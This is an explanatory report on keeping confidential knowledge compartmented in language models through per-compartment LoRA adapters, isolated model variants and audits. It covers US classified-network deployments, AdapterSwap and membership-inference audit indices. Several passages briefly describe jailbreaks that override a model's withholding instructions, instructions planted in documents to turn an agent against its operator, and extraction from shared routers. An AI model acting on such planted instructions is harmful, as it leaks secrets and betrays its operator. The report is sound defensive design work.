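# Separate adapters and model variants for compartmented knowledge

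## Compartments, clearances and adapters

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If an organisation trains such a model on its confidential files, the model will answer questions that no public model could, but it may also answer them for people who are not authorised to read the files.

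Separate adapters and model variants are a way to limit who can get answers based on an organisation's confidential material. The organisation sorts the material into compartments, trains a separate adapter or model on each, and lets users query only the ones their permissions cover. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a shared base model. A model variant is a full copy of the model that serves one compartment or one network. Intelligence agencies, armed forces, hospitals and law firms all need to restrict access in some form, and so do AI developers, whose research methods are valuable to competitors. Most of the evidence comes from government and corporate settings, so it applies to AI developers partly by analogy.

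### Need-to-know

The US government classifies information at levels such as Secret and Top Secret, according to the damage its disclosure would do. If levels were the only restriction, anyone cleared for Top Secret could read everything classified Top Secret. Compartments further limit access to the people who need the information. NIST, the US standards agency, defines compartmentalization in its glossary as a nonhierarchical grouping of information that controls access more finely than levels alone can.

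US Executive Order 13526 allows a person access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. NIST's glossary entry *need-to-know* defines the term as a decision by an authorised holder of the information that the recipient requires it to carry out official duties. People loosely call the finding of eligibility a clearance, but it does not grant access on its own. For language models, it is more useful to define a clearance narrowly, as permission to read one compartment. One person may hold several clearances.

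A compartment is a body of data that all requires the same permission to read. In the Oracle Labs study *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) call this a security domain and give the example of files that share a group in their access control lists. Other writers call it a silo or a data group.

Fraunhofer's *Need To Know*, a page of collected definitions, treats need-to-know and "least privilege" as the same idea, with the first term generally applied to people and the second to processes. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks on its own by reading files and running code. Agents are processes, but they read documents and write up what they find much as employees do. It therefore makes sense to treat them as holders of clearances in their own right.

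### Why file permissions stop working

A file server compares a user's identity with a file's access list each time the user tries to open the file. The check works because the file remains a distinct object with a list attached.

Training does not keep files separate in the way access lists require. The training software gives the model a passage, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. It adjusts the same weights for passages from every file. After many thousands of these steps, no weight belongs to any one file, so the original access lists can't be applied to the weights. Every query runs through the same weights, whoever sends it.

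Jayaraman and colleagues write that access controls "can completely break down" when one model, tuned on segregated data, serves people with different privileges. Their example is a clinic where doctors, nurses, technicians, administrators and patients all use a model trained on the whole clinic's data. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, reports an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read covert reports on Chinese military technology, but could ask an assistant trained on all of the CIA's secrets for the real names of the agency's sources in Asia. Raymond now runs a company that sells an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in making this argument. But Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, raised the same concern about a model shared across the whole US Defense Department,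 according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

Withholding the data avoids the leak but also gives up the benefit. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German that a model given enough material to be useful contains too much information.

The easiest remedy is to use the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation, to tell the model what to withhold. Jayaraman and colleagues accept that this can curb some leakage, but it fails against jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to override the instructions. They also argue that access control is absolute, so a method that only makes leaks unlikely does not qualify. Much of the later disagreement is about whether an organisation should hold a language model to that standard or accept a measured failure rate.

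Until recently, this was a question about the future for the US military. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reported that models on classified networks had been able to read secret documents but not to learn from them. A model reads a document when software places it in the model's input for one query, and the software can first check the user's permission. Learning means that the document changes the model's weights. The Pentagon planned to test how well models perform with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite imagery, before training copies of commercial models in accredited data centres. By September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) was reporting early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, although tuning a model for military work need not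 involve classified data.

### Fine-tuning and the low-rank adapter

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller body of data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a new model as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes 350 gigabytes of storage, and that a hundred copies take about 35 terabytes.

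Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, is now the usual kind of adapter in work on compartments. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. In an ordinary layer, a matrix W multiplies a list of input numbers x to give an output h = Wx. LoRA freezes W, so that training cannot change it, and adds a second path beside it:

h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The engineer chooses r, the rank, to be far smaller than d or k. A reduces the k input numbers to r numbers, and B expands those to d numbers. The adapter can therefore shift the layer's output along at most r independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning has no such limit. Hu and colleagues also multiply BAx by a constant, which changes the strength of the adapter's effect but not its number of parameters.

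Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Training changes only A and B.

The saving is easy to compute. A matrix of 4096 by 4096 has 16,777,216 weights, or about 16.8 million. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of an adapter for one matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions. At rank 16 that is

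16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 weights,

which is 1/128 of the full matrix, or 0.8%. The size grows in proportion to the rank, so rank 64 needs 524,288 weights, about 3.1%. A model contains many such matrices and the engineer need not adapt all of them, so the share of the whole model can be much smaller. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, at rank 4, and got an adapter of 35 megabytes, roughly a ten-thousandth of the model. A hundred of these plus one shared base model take about 354 gigabytes.

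For access control, where the new knowledge is stored matters more than the adapter's small size. Training leaves W unchanged, so everything that the compartment's data changed is in A and B, which an operator can store as a separate file. Without that file, the base model is exactly what it was before. An organisation can also switch adapters on a running model by subtracting one product BA from the weights and adding another. The adapter file is once more a distinct object to which an organisation can attach an access list. All this assumes that nobody trained the base model on the compartment's data.

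It is less clear how much an adapter can hold. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change a model needs when it adapts to a new task has low rank, and their tests supported this for tasks such as classifying sentences, writing database queries and summarising conversations. Those tasks mostly teach a model to use what it already knows in a new way, whereas a compartment of secrets consists largely of facts that the base model was not trained on. In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) trained adapters to remember documents, using ranks of 32 and 64. They found that adapters trained on smaller groups of documents tended to predict them better, which they attributed to having more weights per token of training text. The 0.8% above therefore only illustrates the arithmetic, and a real compartment may need more.

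### Perplexity and membership inference

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each actual next token, so 1 is perfect prediction and 15 is about as uncertain as a random pick among 15 equally likely tokens. Fleshman and Van Durme used it to test whether withholding an adapter also withholds the information it learned. They gave the system the first half of each of a set of web documents and measured perplexity on the second half. With Llama-2, an open model from Meta, perplexity was 2.4 when the system could choose from all the adapters and 15.2 when it could not use the one trained on the document's website. But perplexity is an average over many tokens, so one short secret could leak without changing it much.

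Membership inference is a test that estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. Models tend to predict text they have trained on better than comparable text they have not, so the simplest version computes the perplexity of a candidate text and guesses "member" if it falls below some threshold. This version can mistake bland or formulaic text for training data, because any model predicts such text well. A better test compares the model with a reference model that never saw the data, and for an adapter the base model can serve as that reference. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) evaluated fifteen membership tests, five of which used the base model in this way, on LoRA-tuned models and reported an AUC of 0.775 even under conservative training settings. AUC is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker can use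 such a test to learn that a particular document exists in a compartment. Jayaraman and colleagues use it as an audit tool by activating one compartment's adapter and checking how cleanly the test separates that compartment's data from everyone else's. A high score, which a privacy researcher would treat as a leak, is a good result in this audit because it means that the adapters hold different things.

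### An invented AI developer

The rest of the discussion needs a concrete case, and the following one is made up. An AI developer wants its staff and its research agents to have a model that knows the company's own methods. It sorts those methods into four compartments:

- The pretraining data recipe: which sources go into the main training run, in what proportions, and after what filtering.
- The architecture: how the network's layers fit together, along with the record of designs that failed and why.
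- The reinforcement-learning methods: the tasks and reward rules for the later stage of training, in which the model improves by trial and feedback.
- The inference code: the software that runs the finished model for users.

Six of the holders, three people and three agents, show how the clearances overlap.

| Holder | Data recipe | Architecture | Reinforcement learning | Inference code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
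| Head of research | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pretraining engineer | yes | yes | no | no |
| Serving engineer | no | yes | no | yes |
| Data-cleaning agent | yes | no | no | no |
| Experiment agent | no | no | yes | yes |
| Code-repair agent | no | no | no | yes |

Suppose a new model handles long documents worse than its predecessor. The cause could be the data recipe, the architecture, or how the two interact. The pretraining engineer is cleared to see everything relevant, while the data-cleaning agent should get an answer based only on the recipe. Four compartments allow fifteen combinations of clearances, though a real organisation would use only some of them.

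The compartments are also less separate than the table suggests. Inference code has to specify the network's layers, so the code-repair agent will learn the final architecture from the code, whatever its clearances. The architecture compartment can still protect the reasoning behind the design and the failed designs, which may well be more valuable to a competitor. Unlike a hospital, this developer employs people to build and run models, so some of the staff restricted by the access rules will have the skill, and perhaps the system privileges, to access the weights directly.

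### Four views

*Permit* (2026), a proposal for permission-aware models, describes existing rule-based controls as attaching rules to data, parts of the model or user roles. Researchers and practitioners hold four main views on where an organisation should put the barrier.

- Each compartment needs its own model on its own network, so that people without the clearance cannot reach the machine that holds the knowledge.
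- One adapter per compartment is enough, as Fleshman and Van Durme and Jayaraman and colleagues propose, provided that the system around a shared base model loads only the adapters that the user's clearances allow.
- One model can check credentials itself, either through training to refuse by role, which *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) puts to the test, or through steering of its internal activity according to the user's permissions, as in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).
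- Secrets should stay out of the weights altogether, and software should fetch the documents that a user may read at the moment of the query, which is the retrieval approach of the companies in German's report.

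## The view that each compartment needs its own model on its own network

The case for full separation starts with the ordinary failures of shared systems, which can give a secret to someone without the clearance. Suppose the invented AI developer runs one server for all four of its compartments and relies on software to load the right adapter for each user. A bug could load the data recipe's adapter for the code-repair agent. An attacker who breaks in through one user's session could copy another compartment's weights from the server's memory. Someone could save a log of past answers in a folder that the whole company can open.

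Suppose the developer puts the model that learned the data recipe on its own machines, in a locked room, on a network with no connection to any other, and runs the code-repair agent elsewhere. Whatever bugs the software around that agent contains, none of its requests can reach the machine that holds the recipe. People outside the room can't jailbreak the model either, because they have no way to send it a prompt. Separation also limits the company's own engineers. On a shared server, one administrator can usually read everything, whereas an administrator of the inference-code network would have no account on the data-recipe network.

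Giving each compartment its own model on its own network comes closer than any other design to the absolute standard that Jayaraman and colleagues set for access control. Some risk remains, because a cleared person can write down an answer and take it outside, and staff have to bring in software updates. But security officers dealt with both problems long before language models existed.

Supporters also argue that an isolated model is easier to approve. A US agency may not run a system on a classified network until an official grants it an authority to operate, which means assessors have checked its security controls and the official accepts the remaining risk. With an isolated model, assessors mostly check familiar things: who can enter the room, which cables leave it, who has an account, and how staff move files in and out. They can treat the weights like any other classified file. A shared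 model must keep secrets from some of its own users, so assessors would have to judge how it responds to prompts that nobody has tried yet.

I would put less weight on this point than supporters do.

Getting a commercial model onto a classified network is still slow, and the process is unsettled. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is piloting AI agents to do some of the paperwork for authorities to operate. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked an advisory board in October 2026 to study how commercial AI and cloud services get onto classified networks. Among other things, the board will consider whether several military services and intelligence agencies could all accept a common authorisation. Without one, an organisation with twenty isolated networks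 may need about twenty approvals.

### Frontier models on classified networks

The US government has run commercial language models on isolated networks since 2024. Almost all of the record from this use concerns models that read secrets, so there is little evidence on whether isolation is enough for a model that has learned them.

The Pentagon grades its cloud environments by "impact level". Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information up to Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

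Microsoft made the earliest well-known deployment. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company had placed OpenAI's GPT-4 on a top-secret government cloud disconnected from the internet, where about 10,000 people could in principle use it. Microsoft ran the cloud and kept the model static, so GPT-4 could read files that users gave it but its weights never changed. Microsoft said this stopped the model from absorbing secret information.

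In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers that work in classified environments. They were true model variants, because Anthropic had tuned them to refuse less often when a user gave them classified material. Training a model on classified material is a different step, and according to The Decoder it had not happened on classified networks by March 2026. Palantir, a defence software company, hosted Claude inside secure military networks, according to Scientific American, and Breaking Defense places it in Palantir's Maven toolkit. Anthropic did not run the networks itself. In February 2026, Claude was still the only model from the leading AI companies available in classified settings, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*.

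OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, at the end of that month. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment in classified environments that runs only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI keeps control of the "safety stack", the software that screens how people use the model, and can run and update classifiers to check that nobody crosses the agreed limits. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part. A later amendment excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement. OpenAI does not name the network or the cloud host, or say whether the models learn from what they read.

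These terms make it hard to seal the network completely. To check how the department uses the model, OpenAI needs either staff inside the network who can see some of that use or a channel that carries information out. To update the classifiers, someone has to bring new files in. Clearances for OpenAI's staff make this acceptable to the government, but each of them is another person with access whose need-to-know someone must decide. An AI developer that isolated its own models would have a smaller version of the same problem with its security and safety teams.

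The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published in May 2026, announces agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection. It says that all eight will provide resources for both IL6 and IL7, but gives no dates. By September about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude, and Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT, so the new models were clearly in use.

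GenAI.mil is separate, although press accounts sometimes confuse the two. It is the department's general AI platform for unclassified work, and it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would join the platform, and OpenAI told Reuters that this deal covered only unclassified use. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil accepts controlled unclassified information at IL5, keeps the data within its own environment and does not use it for training.

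A Pentagon official quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) spoke of extending the platform to IL6 and IL7. Edwards, citing Defense One, describes it as already hosting companies' models at those levels. That is probably a confusion with the May agreements, because the same article quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying the department was still "looking at" higher classification levels.

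| Deployment | Network | Who runs it | Does it learn from what it reads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | Isolated top-secret cloud | Microsoft | No |
| Claude and Claude Gov, from 2025 | Classified networks | Palantir hosts Claude in Maven | No, as of March 2026 |
| OpenAI's models, 2026 agreement | Classified cloud; IL6 and IL7 under the May agreements | OpenAI runs the safety stack; the cloud host is not public | Not stated |
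| ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil, 2026 | Unclassified, IL5 | The department runs the platform | No |

### The plan to train on classified data

A static model's usefulness depends on what a user or a search tool gives it. An analyst looking for a pattern across ten years of surveillance reports can fit only some of them into the model's input. Training the model on all of them might let it pick up regularities that no single query would show, which is presumably part of the attraction for the Pentagon.

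MIT Technology Review reported the plan in March 2026 on the word of a US defence official, and The Decoder and Engadget passed it on. The department was discussing secure environments in which companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models. In outline, the work would go like this:

1. The department tests how well models perform with unclassified data.
2. A copy of a company's model goes into a data centre that the government has accredited for classified work.
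3. There the copy trains on classified data, which could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.
4. The department keeps ownership of the data. Company staff see it only in rare cases, and only with the appropriate clearance.

The Decoder describes the report as the first known sign that makers of large language models might train directly on classified data. Earlier contracts covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data.

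Training a copy inside the accredited data centre leaves the commercial model unchanged. This protects the company's other customers, and a member of the public who uses ChatGPT could not extract anything from the surveillance reports. The copy can never go back to the company, because once its weights have absorbed secret reports, the government has to treat the whole file as secret. The company could not use it to improve its commercial products without taking classified information out of the building. Owning the data also does not settle who controls the trained weights, which contain both the company's most valuable property and the government's secrets.

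There is no public report that such training has begun. In July 2026, The Next Web (2026) described plans by the cloud company CoreWeave and a partner to sell a classified cloud for training and running models. These plans suggest that suppliers expect demand, but they don't show whether anyone has started training. The "military-tuned" models in Vincent's September article are weaker evidence than the phrase implies, because the officials who described using "government-tuned" models were talking about GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. A classified training run may have started without being disclosed.

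### Different needs-to-know on one network

Aalok Mehta's concern about one model shared across the whole department is the main objection to the March plan. Everyone on a network may hold the right level of clearance and still have no need to know each other's secrets. Isolating the network does not stop one of them from asking the model about another's operation, because the person asking already has access to it.

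Under Pentagon computer-security rules of the 1980s, a system ran in "dedicated" mode if every user had both a clearance and a need-to-know for everything on it, and in "system high" mode if every user had the clearance but needed only part of the contents. A model trained on a network's entire contents is safe in dedicated mode. But not every user of a large classified network needs everything on it, and without good internal barriers, users can copy material unrelated to their work. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from the military's secret network and gave them to WikiLeaks. Manning was cleared to use the network, but most of the cables had nothing to do with her job.

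Mehta's objection mostly does not apply to the static deployments. GPT-4 could serve 10,000 people on one network because its weights contained nothing secret, so users could get out only what they or their software had put in. Training on classified data removes this protection. Under the March plan, physical separation would be more necessary because the weights themselves would be secret, but it would also be less sufficient because users on the network could get out secrets from the training data.

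A defender of separate networks can answer that the remaining leak is much less serious. A secret that reaches a cleared colleague has not reached a foreign government, and the colleague has signed a nondisclosure agreement and can go to prison for passing it on. This is a fair point about the average case but less reassuring about the worst one, because organisations create compartments largely to limit the damage that a single disloyal insider can do, and a model that answers questions about everything would save such a person a great deal of searching. The argument is weaker still for AI agents, because nondisclosure agreements and the threat of prison do not deter them. An attacker may also be able to turn an agent against its operator by planting instructions in a document that the agent reads.

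### More variants, or a second mechanism

Supporters of separation can reply to Mehta that if two groups on a network have different needs-to-know, each should get its own variant on its own smaller network. This restores the original guarantee, but the number of models can grow quickly, depending on how the organisation handles people with several clearances.

With one model per compartment, the hypothetical developer needs four. The pretraining engineer has two models on two networks, and neither model can trace the problem with long documents if it comes from how the recipe and the architecture interact. The engineer would have to question each model separately and work out the connection alone, even though help with such connections is a good part of why the company wanted a model.

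The developer could instead train one model for each combination of clearances that somebody holds. With n compartments there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, so the 15 for four compartments become 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Most would go unused, but the six holders in the invented company have six different sets of clearances, so even this small group needs six models on six networks. The separate hardware is expensive, and there is a security cost as well. Counting the clearances in the table gives the number of places where each secret would now sit:

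| Compartment | Networks that hold a model trained on it |
|---|---|
| Data recipe | 3 |
| Architecture | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 |
| Inference code | 4 |

A thief who wants the inference code can now choose among four networks and attack the least secure one. Separation by combination therefore gives up some protection against theft to keep colleagues apart.

The other reply keeps one network for everyone at a given level and adds software that decides what each of them can see. The physical barrier still stops outsiders. The software could use any of the approaches in the remaining three views, which are an adapter for each compartment, a model that checks credentials, and retrieval. An April article in Fortune (2026) illustrates retrieval with an analyst who asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a secure library of classified reports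 and passes what it finds to a commercial language model, which writes the answer. The article compares the search to stepping into a secure room for a briefing on a need-to-know basis.

This looks like the more realistic arrangement for a large organisation, and it resembles how classified networks already handle ordinary files. But within the network it gives up the main advantage of physical separation, because a routing error can again expose one compartment to a person cleared only for another. The outer barrier still limits who that person can be.

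Both replies work only if someone has sorted the documents correctly. OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* points out that software can enforce need-to-know only if every item carries accurate, machine-readable tags, and that classified archives contain decades of inconsistently tagged data. In a memo of 5 October 2026, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Pentagon's deputy secretary wrote that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap vital data in "stovepipes". An Air Force notice from August mentioned high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

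Overclassification mainly makes a document less useful, because it ends up on a network where the people who need it cannot use it. A document marked too low, or put in the wrong compartment, is more dangerous, and the danger is greater with a trained variant than with a library. A librarian who finds the mistake can move the file, but once a model has trained on it, the organisation has to retrain the model or find some way to remove what it learned.

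An AI developer has a further difficulty that an intelligence agency mostly lacks, because the developer's secrets are instructions for building something. The computers that run the main training job need the data recipe and the architecture together, and the servers that answer customers need the architecture and the inference code. The company can isolate the models that answer questions about these compartments, but it cannot isolate the compartments from each other when it uses them. Its researchers and agents would also lose the easy connections they are used to. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. That is a single anecdote about an unclassified platform, but even a much smaller loss would matter to a company that depends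 on fast research. For such a company, full separation probably makes most sense for material, such as the record of failed designs, that few people need and that they rarely have to combine with anything else.

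## The view that one adapter per compartment is enough

Supporters of adapters keep everyone on one network and one base model, and rely on the serving software to separate the compartments. Each compartment's knowledge is stored in its own adapter file, which the software loads only for users with the matching clearance. Supporters argue that nobody can extract knowledge from a model if the server never loaded the weights that store it. If they are right, protecting the secrets requires only an ordinary permission check, of the kind file servers have performed for decades.

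### Weights that the server never loads

The argument relies on LoRA leaving the base weights W frozen. When the code-repair agent asks a question, the server loads the inference-code adapter and leaves the data recipe's adapter on disk. The answer can depend only on the prompt, W, the inference-code adapter and the random numbers used to pick tokens, none of which contains any trace of the recipe.

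If two versions of the company differed only in their data recipe, the code-repair agent would get the same answers in both, given the same random numbers, so it could not work out which company it was working for by asking questions. Security researchers call this property noninterference. A model that has learned to refuse questions about the recipe lacks it, because the recipe has shaped the weights that process the agent's prompts, and a jailbreak that overrides the refusal may reveal the information. No design, including one with noninterference, could stop the agent from guessing the recipe from published research.

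The company still has to load the right adapters for each user. It has six holders and four compartments, so its table contains 24 yes-or-no decisions. An engineer can test all of these decisions, but nobody can test every prompt. This is the main reason supporters think a shared base model can meet an absolute standard of access control.

### AdapterSwap

Fleshman and Van Durme illustrate their system, AdapterSwap, with an imaginary hospital. A cardiologist and someone in the finance office both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on appointment notes and patient records, while the finance office's draws on payroll and supply spending. The finance office therefore learns the hospital's cost without seeing what any patient paid.

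The system works in six steps:

1. The organisation splits its data by permission, then splits large groups again so that each adapter takes a manageable time to train.
2. It trains one LoRA adapter on each group, always on the same frozen base model.
3. It builds a retriever, a small separate program that estimates which adapter suits a question. An existing language model turns sample texts from each group into lists of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. A statistical method compresses the lists in the way that best separates the groups, and the retriever learns where each group's texts tend to lie.
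4. When a user sends a question, the retriever converts it in the same way and ranks the adapters by how typical the question would be of each group.
5. The software drops every adapter that the user may not use.
6. It adds the highest-ranked remaining adapter to the base model, which writes the answer.

The system can also combine the top two or three adapters, but this made its predictions much worse in the tests. Because the software removes forbidden adapters before it chooses one, a mistake by the retriever gives the user a worse answer but does not expose a compartment. A user with only one permitted adapter doesn't need a retriever.

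For their test, Fleshman and Van Durme took pages from 21 websites, including Booking.com, Wired and the PLOS scientific journals, and treated each site as a compartment. Each site contributed between about 10,600 and 85,600 pages, for a total of a little over a million. They trained a set of adapters for each of four open models with about seven billion weights, then measured perplexity on the second halves of pages, with and without access to the adapter for the page's own site. Without access, the system used the best-ranked of the remaining 20 adapters.

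| Base model | Retriever's first choice is correct | Perplexity without access | Perplexity with access | Perplexity if the choice were always correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 77% | 16.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 69% | 68.0 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 81% | 15.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 28.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The retriever works reasonably well. The correct adapter was among its top three in 93% to 95% of cases, and a single random choice among the 21 adapters would be correct about 5% of the time.

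The "without access" figures probably exaggerate the value of the missing knowledge, because in that condition the system used another website's adapter instead of the bare base model. Ten training passes over hotel listings may well make a model worse at predicting a biology article, so part of the gap could be damage from the wrong adapter. Gemma's 68.0 looks like an example of such damage. But all the pages came from the public web, and the base models had probably already trained on some of them, which would make the gap smaller than it would be for real secrets.

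One would test for a leak by checking whether a user without access can predict the restricted pages better than someone who has only the base model. If not, nothing has leaked. The noninterference argument already implies this result when the software works, so the design's security rests more on that argument than on the experiment. But the experiment does show that the adapters learned a lot about their own pages, so withholding an adapter keeps valuable information from the user.

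The argument has one gap, at step 3. The organisation fits the retriever on samples from every compartment, so the secrets influence a component that all users share. Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) warn in a later paper, *SEQR*, that an attacker could extract information from a router trained across protected data. Their replacement needs no such training. It feeds the question through the adapters, measures the size of each one's contribution BAx, adjusts for adapters that produce larger outputs on everything, and picks the adapter with the largest result. On ten language tasks, this method averaged 93.5% of the correct adapter's score.

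Other researchers have proposed much the same design for company chatbots. *AC-LoRA* keeps a separate adapter for each restricted dataset and selects among them by the user's permissions and by similarity to the question.

### Defining and auditing access control

AdapterSwap shows how to build such a system, but an outside auditor could learn little from its perplexity test. In a paper at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, Jayaraman and colleagues set out to define what it means for a model to enforce access control and how someone could check that it does.

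They place the model inside a larger system that handles logins. The system checks a user's credentials, looks up S_u, the set of compartments the user may read, and attaches it to each of the user's queries. Users cannot see or edit S_u. The system uses a mapping between compartments and the weights trained on them to decide which weights will answer the query.

An answer is a *relevant response* for a user if the model produced it using only the weights trained on that user's compartments and any weights that belong to no compartment, such as the base model's. The model enforces access control correctly if every answer it gives to any user is relevant in this sense. The term is a little misleading, because a relevant answer can still be wrong or off topic. The definition concerns only which weights produced the answer. This makes it possible to prove that access control is correct, because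 an engineer can check which adapters were active but cannot easily list everything an answer implies.

An auditor also needs something to measure, because the code may not do what its designers intended. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore define a relevance score, relv, between 0 and 1, which captures how much an answer reflects the data in a set of compartments. Language models generalise, so even a perfect system will not score 1 on its own data or 0 on everyone else's. The useful quantity is the difference, which they call *access advantage*. A model achieves an access advantage of α for the set S_u if

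E[ relv(f(q), S_u) ⊖ relv(f(q), S_v) ] ≥ α

Here q is a question about the data in S_u, f(q) is the model's answer, and S_v is a set of compartments that doesn't overlap S_u. The symbol ⊖ is a difference suited to the score, such as subtraction, and E is the average over questions and choices of S_v.

The audit is a game between an auditor and the system:

1. The auditor picks a set of compartments S_u, logs in as a user who holds it, and asks a question about its data.
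2. The system verifies the credentials and returns an answer.
3. The auditor picks a set S_v that does not overlap with S_u, logs in as a user who holds that one, and asks the same question.
4. The system verifies the new credentials and returns an answer.
5. The auditor scores both answers and concludes that access control works if the difference is at least α.

The auditor can pose as anyone but otherwise sends queries like an ordinary user. In the invented company, an auditor could log in as the data-cleaning agent and ask what share of the pretraining data is computer code, then ask again as the code-repair agent. The first answer should match the recipe much better than the second.

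The two sets of compartments must not overlap, because shared compartments would produce similar answers and make a working system look broken. The auditor should not compare the pretraining engineer with the serving engineer, since both have access to the architecture. The pretraining engineer and the experiment agent share no compartments, so the auditor can compare them. The head of research can read everything, so the auditor can't compare the head with anyone.

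### Two indices and their results

Jayaraman and colleagues measure access advantage in two ways. The *domain distinguishability index* is the score of the membership-inference audit described earlier, usually its AUC, averaged over all pairs of compartments. If a bug loaded two compartments' adapters at once, texts from both would look like training data and the score would fall towards 0.5. Most membership-inference tests need the model's token probabilities as well as its written answers, but an internal auditor can normally get those probabilities.

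The *utility gap index* measures how much worse the model performs with the wrong adapter. The auditor asks questions about one compartment's data, first with that compartment's adapter active and then with another's, takes the absolute difference in quality, and averages over all pairs. If the music adapter answers 55% of the music questions word for word and the sports adapter answers 5%, the gap for that pair is 0.50. Jayaraman and colleagues also score answers by similarity of meaning, which produces smaller gaps because a wrong answer can resemble the right one. For exact matches, they consider a gap above 0.2 enough to infer that access control is working.

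The experiments used adapters for two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-0.1-7B, trained on five datasets. The table gives the distinguishability of the Llama adapters for a user with one compartment, from the weakest to the strongest of five membership tests.

| Dataset | Compartments | Training items | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | 2,936 | 0.98–1.00 |
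| GPQA | Graduate-level questions in three sciences | 360 | 0.95–1.00 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions on ten topics | 4,089 | 0.98–0.99 |
| RCV1 | Reuters news in four categories | 45,622 | 0.93–1.00 |
| PubMedQA | Ten clusters of medical articles | 200,000 | 0.77–1.00 |

The utility gap was largest on SimpleQA, where it reached about 0.50 for exact answers. It was substantial on three other datasets and close to zero on PubMedQA.

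PubMedQA is the most informative case because its compartments are artificial. The other datasets came with topics, but Jayaraman and colleagues used a program to sort this one large collection of medical articles into ten clusters of similar texts. The clusters share a source, a style and much medical knowledge, so an adapter trained on one cluster answers questions about another almost as well as questions about its own. An auditor who measured only the utility gap would have concluded that the access control had failed.

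The membership tests still told the clusters apart, because each adapter had trained on particular articles and predicted them better than others of the same kind. With the threshold set to misidentify 1% of the articles from other clusters, a simple test based on how well the model predicts a text identified only 16% of the active cluster's articles. A test that also compared the adapted model with the base model identified 98%. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that distinguishability is the better index for audits, and the evidence supports them, although they note that the index is only as good as the best available membership test.

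For comparison, they trained a single shared adapter with a short tag, such as "use domain 1", in front of each query. All the AUC scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.59, and the utility gap was near zero. The tags differed by only one or two tokens, and the model apparently ignored them. A better format might have worked, so this is weak evidence against credentials inside the prompt. It is more useful as evidence that the index drops to chance when a model does not keep domains separate.

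The invented AI developer would probably also have to rely on distinguishability. Its inference code and its architecture describe the same network, so either adapter might answer many questions about the other compartment. If the utility gap were small, the developer could not tell from the gap whether this overlap or a bug had caused it.

Both indices average over many texts, so, like perplexity, they could miss a single leaked fact. An audit that uses a few test accounts could also miss a bug that affects only one real user in a thousand. Jayaraman and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the results give little evidence of how much the scores vary between training runs. *PermDoRA* (2026), a later paper, also assesses its adapters with membership tests and offers no formal privacy guarantee.

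### Less data for each adapter

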